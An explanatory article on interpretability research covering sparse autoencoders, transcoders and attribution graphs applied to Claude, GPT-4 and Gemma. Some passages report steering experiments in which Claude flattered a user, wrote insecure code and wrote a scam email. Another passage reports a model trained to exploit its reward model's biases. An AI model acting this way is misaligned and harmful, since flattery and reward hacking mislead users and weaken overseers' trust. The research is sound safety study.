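A feature for errors in code gave more rigorous evidence, because anyone can check whether code is correct. It activated on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on other mistakes, such as dividing by zero. Clamping the feature to a high value made Claude produce an error message for a correct program. Clamping it to a large negative value made Claude give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.

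Another feature activated on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. When the team forced this feature on, Claude gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

The team had interpreted these features from texts that activated them, then tested them on texts that did not. The effects matched the interpretations, which is good evidence that the interpretations are roughly right. But clamping a feature at several times its maximum activation puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself, so the feature's effect on the output in these experiments may differ from its effect in ordinary use.

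### What the dictionaries missed

Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The team searched the dictionaries for features representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to find out which concepts had one. A concept's frequency in the training text mattered most. If a dictionary has N working features, a concept has about an even chance of having its own feature when it makes up slightly less than one in N tokens. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is roughly one in 12 million. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

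The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Features also split in larger dictionaries, as they had in the one-layer model. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

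Templeton and colleagues thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete, even for the one layer they studied. With existing methods, finding every feature in every layer would take more computing power than was used to train Claude. They also had no direct way to tell whether a dictionary was good, since the training loss does not measure whether people can understand its features.

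### Features for flattery, fraud and secrecy

Some features concerned behaviour that developers want to prevent. When researchers clamped a feature for insecure code at five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a common security flaw. Clamping a feature for flattery made it call a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius. Clamping a feature for scam emails made it write one, which it normally refused to do.

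The team also used features to correct a false statement by Claude. When asked to forget a word, Claude agreed, although a transformer can't delete a word from the text it is processing. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. Clamping this feature at twice its maximum made Claude repeat the word and explain that it could not forget the word. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty had the same effect.

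Anthropic's researchers warned against reading much into these results. The training text contains many stories about liars and flatterers, so a model that predicts such text well should have features for them. The researchers considered it more important to learn when these features activate, and said their work did not show that any feature was useful for safety.

### GPT-4 and Gemma

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4. They replaced the penalty on total activation with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to 0. Training then minimises only the reconstruction error. The remaining activations keep their full strength, so the DNA feature in the earlier example would stay at 2.

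They also avoided most dead features by starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and adding a term to the loss that trains dead features to predict whatever the working ones have missed. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million features, only 7 per cent were dead. Without these measures, the share reached 90 per cent in some experiments.

When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with this autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent as much computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on the measure that earlier papers used, which compares the reconstruction with setting the whole residual stream to zero. Zeroing the stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. OpenAI's comparison is more informative, and it suggests that what the autoencoder leaves out contributes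 a lot to GPT-4's advantage over older models.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations more accurately without explaining them better. With an unlimited dictionary and one active feature per token, it could give every possible activation its own direction. The reconstruction error would be zero, but the dictionary would only be a list of examples.

Outsiders could not repeat this work on Claude or GPT-4. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. They used an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ:

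JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty counts the active features instead of summing their activations, so it does not shrink large activations. Unlike TopK, the method lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2, three sizes |
| Where | middle layer | one layer, five sixths of the way through | every layer of the two smaller models, some of the largest |
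| Features | up to 34 million in one dictionary | 16 million in the largest dictionary | over 30 million in more than 400 dictionaries |
| What limits activity | penalty on total activation | fixed number of active features | thresholds and a penalty on the number of active features |

Training Gemma Scope used more than 20 per cent as much computing power as training GPT-3, mostly because it covered so many layers. Its reconstructions raised the model's loss by an amount that depended on the layer and the number of active features. Replacing the residual stream with a reconstruction raised the loss more than replacing the output of one attention or MLP layer, because later layers get all their information from the stream. The autoencoders did best on mathematics problems and worst on multilingual records of the European Parliament, probably because they were trained mainly on English.

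The new methods improved reconstruction at a given number of active features, but they did not make the features noticeably clearer. People rated features from TopK, JumpReLU and a third type of autoencoder as about equally easy to interpret.

### From features back to circuits

A list of active features doesn't show which ones led to an answer. Templeton and colleagues made a first attempt to identify those features in their paper on Sonnet. They gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it answered "Sacramento". Then they removed each active feature in turn. The five with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by strength of activation and the California feature 97th, so a search for strong activations alone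 would probably have missed them.

They also asked the model about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, while those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect, as expected. The team admitted that it had somewhat cherry-picked the example. It also hadn't shown how the features affected one another, because they all came from the same layer.

To connect features in different layers, researchers have to account for the nonlinear MLP layers in between. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced the MLP layer with a *transcoder*, which predicts the MLP layer's output from that layer's input, rather than reproducing its own input as an autoencoder does. The transcoder uses a wider layer in which few units are active.

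A transcoder feature has an encoder direction e, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the stream. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same position is

aᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i. The part in brackets is the same for every text, and only aᵢ depends on the input. If aᵢ is 2, dᵢ is (1, 0) and eⱼ is (0.8, 0.6), the contribution is 1.6. This gives features in a language model something like the weights between InceptionV1's neurons.

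In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as faithful and as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders. But Lieberum and colleagues found that on Gemma 2, transcoders raised the loss more than autoencoders with the same number of active features. They could not tell whether transcoders work less well on newer models or whether differences in training or a programming error explained the result.

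Another obstacle was that a model may compute one feature partly in each of several layers. In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced *crosscoders*, which learn one dictionary for several layers at once, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder can also learn a shared dictionary for two models, which lets researchers look for features that only one of them has. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues soon reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tended to activate often and have several meanings, which made the most interesting features the hardest to interpret.

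### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In March 2025 Anthropic combined these ideas to trace how a model reaches an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features take their input from the stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output of layer l is

y′ₗ = Σ Wₖₗ aₖ, summed over layers k up to l,

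where aₖ lists the feature activations in layer k and Wₖₗ contains their decoder directions for layer l.

With the transcoder in place of its MLP layers, an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely token as before on about half of a set of test prompts. The team had chosen prompts that the model completed correctly but without great confidence, to leave out trivial cases. Since half is too low for a reliable explanation, they made a separate, corrected version for each prompt they studied:

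1. They ran the original model and recorded its attention patterns and the transcoder's errors.
2. They held the attention patterns fixed and added the errors back, so that the corrected version had exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed directly to each later feature and to the output. With everything else fixed, these contributions simply add up.
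4. They removed features and connections with little influence on the output. This typically left a tenth of the features and lost 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

The result is an *attribution graph*. The errors appear as separate nodes that nobody can interpret, so the graph also shows how incomplete the explanation is.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could work out the state first. The researchers sorted the features into groups by hand, and the graph showed these steps:

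1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that favour "Austin".
4. These features raise the logit of "Austin".

The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", so a shortcut operated alongside the longer route.

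Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself:

| Change | Completion |
| --- | --- |
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | capitals of other states |
| Suppress the capital-naming features | words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features but left the capital-naming features almost unchanged. The California features came from a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. The experiment with the California features is the strongest, because a model that used only a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento".

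The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the completions. The researchers held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any changes before that layer had to agree with the graph. However, they chose their groups before measuring the results.

### Plans, hidden goals and the other three quarters

The team used the same method to study how Haiku wrote rhyming poetry. Given a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the team had expected the model to find the rhyme only on reaching the last word. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because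 the transcoder missed them.

The team also studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. One bias favoured adding a second rhyme about the task after a poem. Features related to these biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when no bias was relevant. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent. For another bias, towards putting chocolate in recipes, most of the influence did not pass through these features, so they only partly explained the model's habits.

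These were the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, the published diagrams covered a small part of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't show what determines where attention heads attend, a gap Anthropic began to address in July 2025 with the work on feature interactions. The method could therefore easily miss a problem, so a search that found nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

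Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later replicated and extended the work together. In their joint commentary, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath returned to the comparison with biology that Olah's team made in 2020. The analogy is a reason to value partial discoveries, but it doesn't show that these tools will find the important ones.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

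The first comparison with probes favoured sparse autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues had used a few positive and negative examples to find certain features. They made a direction from the same examples by subtracting the model's activations on the negative ones from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer Claude as intended. But a direction made from a few sentences also contains whatever else those sentences have in common. The autoencoder had already been trained on a vast amount of text, so the comparison shows an advantage for autoencoders only when labelled examples are scarce.

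Google DeepMind's team cut back its autoencoder work in March 2025 because of tests that used more examples and had a practical goal, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple linear probes on the model's activations did better than probes limited to a few autoencoder features. The difference was clearest on prompts unlike the training examples. This was particularly disappointing because Anthropic's team had hoped that features would generalise well to unfamiliar inputs, as they had from text to images.

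Two known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders could explain much of the gap. They don't fully reconstruct a model's activations, so they lose information that a probe on the activations can use. Large dictionaries also split broad concepts into narrow ones. Sonnet's dictionary had separate features for scam emails, insecure code and biological weapons, so a detector limited to a few features would miss many kinds of harm.

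Templeton and colleagues had already made the main argument for using dictionaries anyway, which is that they can reveal something nobody thought to look for. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone must first suspect it and collect examples. Nobody had planned to look for inner conflict when Claude claimed to forget a word. This is a good reason to use autoencoders for exploration, but relying on it means giving up the claim that they are the best way to monitor a model for a known danger.

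Anthropic's team also used automated tests to compare 100 randomly chosen features from Sonnet with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the features scored much higher. But the earlier experiments on transformers with random weights had shown that such scores are weak evidence. Steering is stronger evidence, because a random network has no sensible behaviour to steer. However, the team did most of its steering with features it had selected, so those experiments don't evaluate the dictionary as a whole.

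### Where the methods stood in 2026

Attribution graphs have a similar problem, because a replacement can produce the right output without following the model's steps. In July 2025, Anthropic published *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note on how transcoders can fail in this way. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a small network with known logical steps to show that the sparsity penalty can itself cause the error.

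For example, suppose a model's first layer computes "x and y", and its second layer combines the result with z to get "x and y and z". A faithful transcoder has one feature for each step, and both are active when x, y and z are all true. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use a single first-layer feature that detects all three and supplies the outputs of both layers. It would need another feature for when x and y are true but z is false, but only one of the two would be active at a time. This would lower the sparsity penalty, but the graph would show the model's two-step computation as a single step.

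This bias did not hide the Texas step in the Dallas example, and the swap to California confirmed that step in Haiku itself. But the bias could have exaggerated the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The 2026 paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues noted that researchers could build useful attribution graphs with a separate transcoder for each layer, or even the original MLP neurons, instead of cross-layer transcoders. The 2026 finding that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do makes using neurons more attractive, because a graph of neurons doesn't need a replacement model that might follow different steps from the original.

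Google released a second set of tools, Gemma Scope 2, despite DeepMind's disappointing tests. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it includes autoencoders and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* extends the methods beyond language to ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences, and reports recovering 82 to 89 per cent of the model's original performance.
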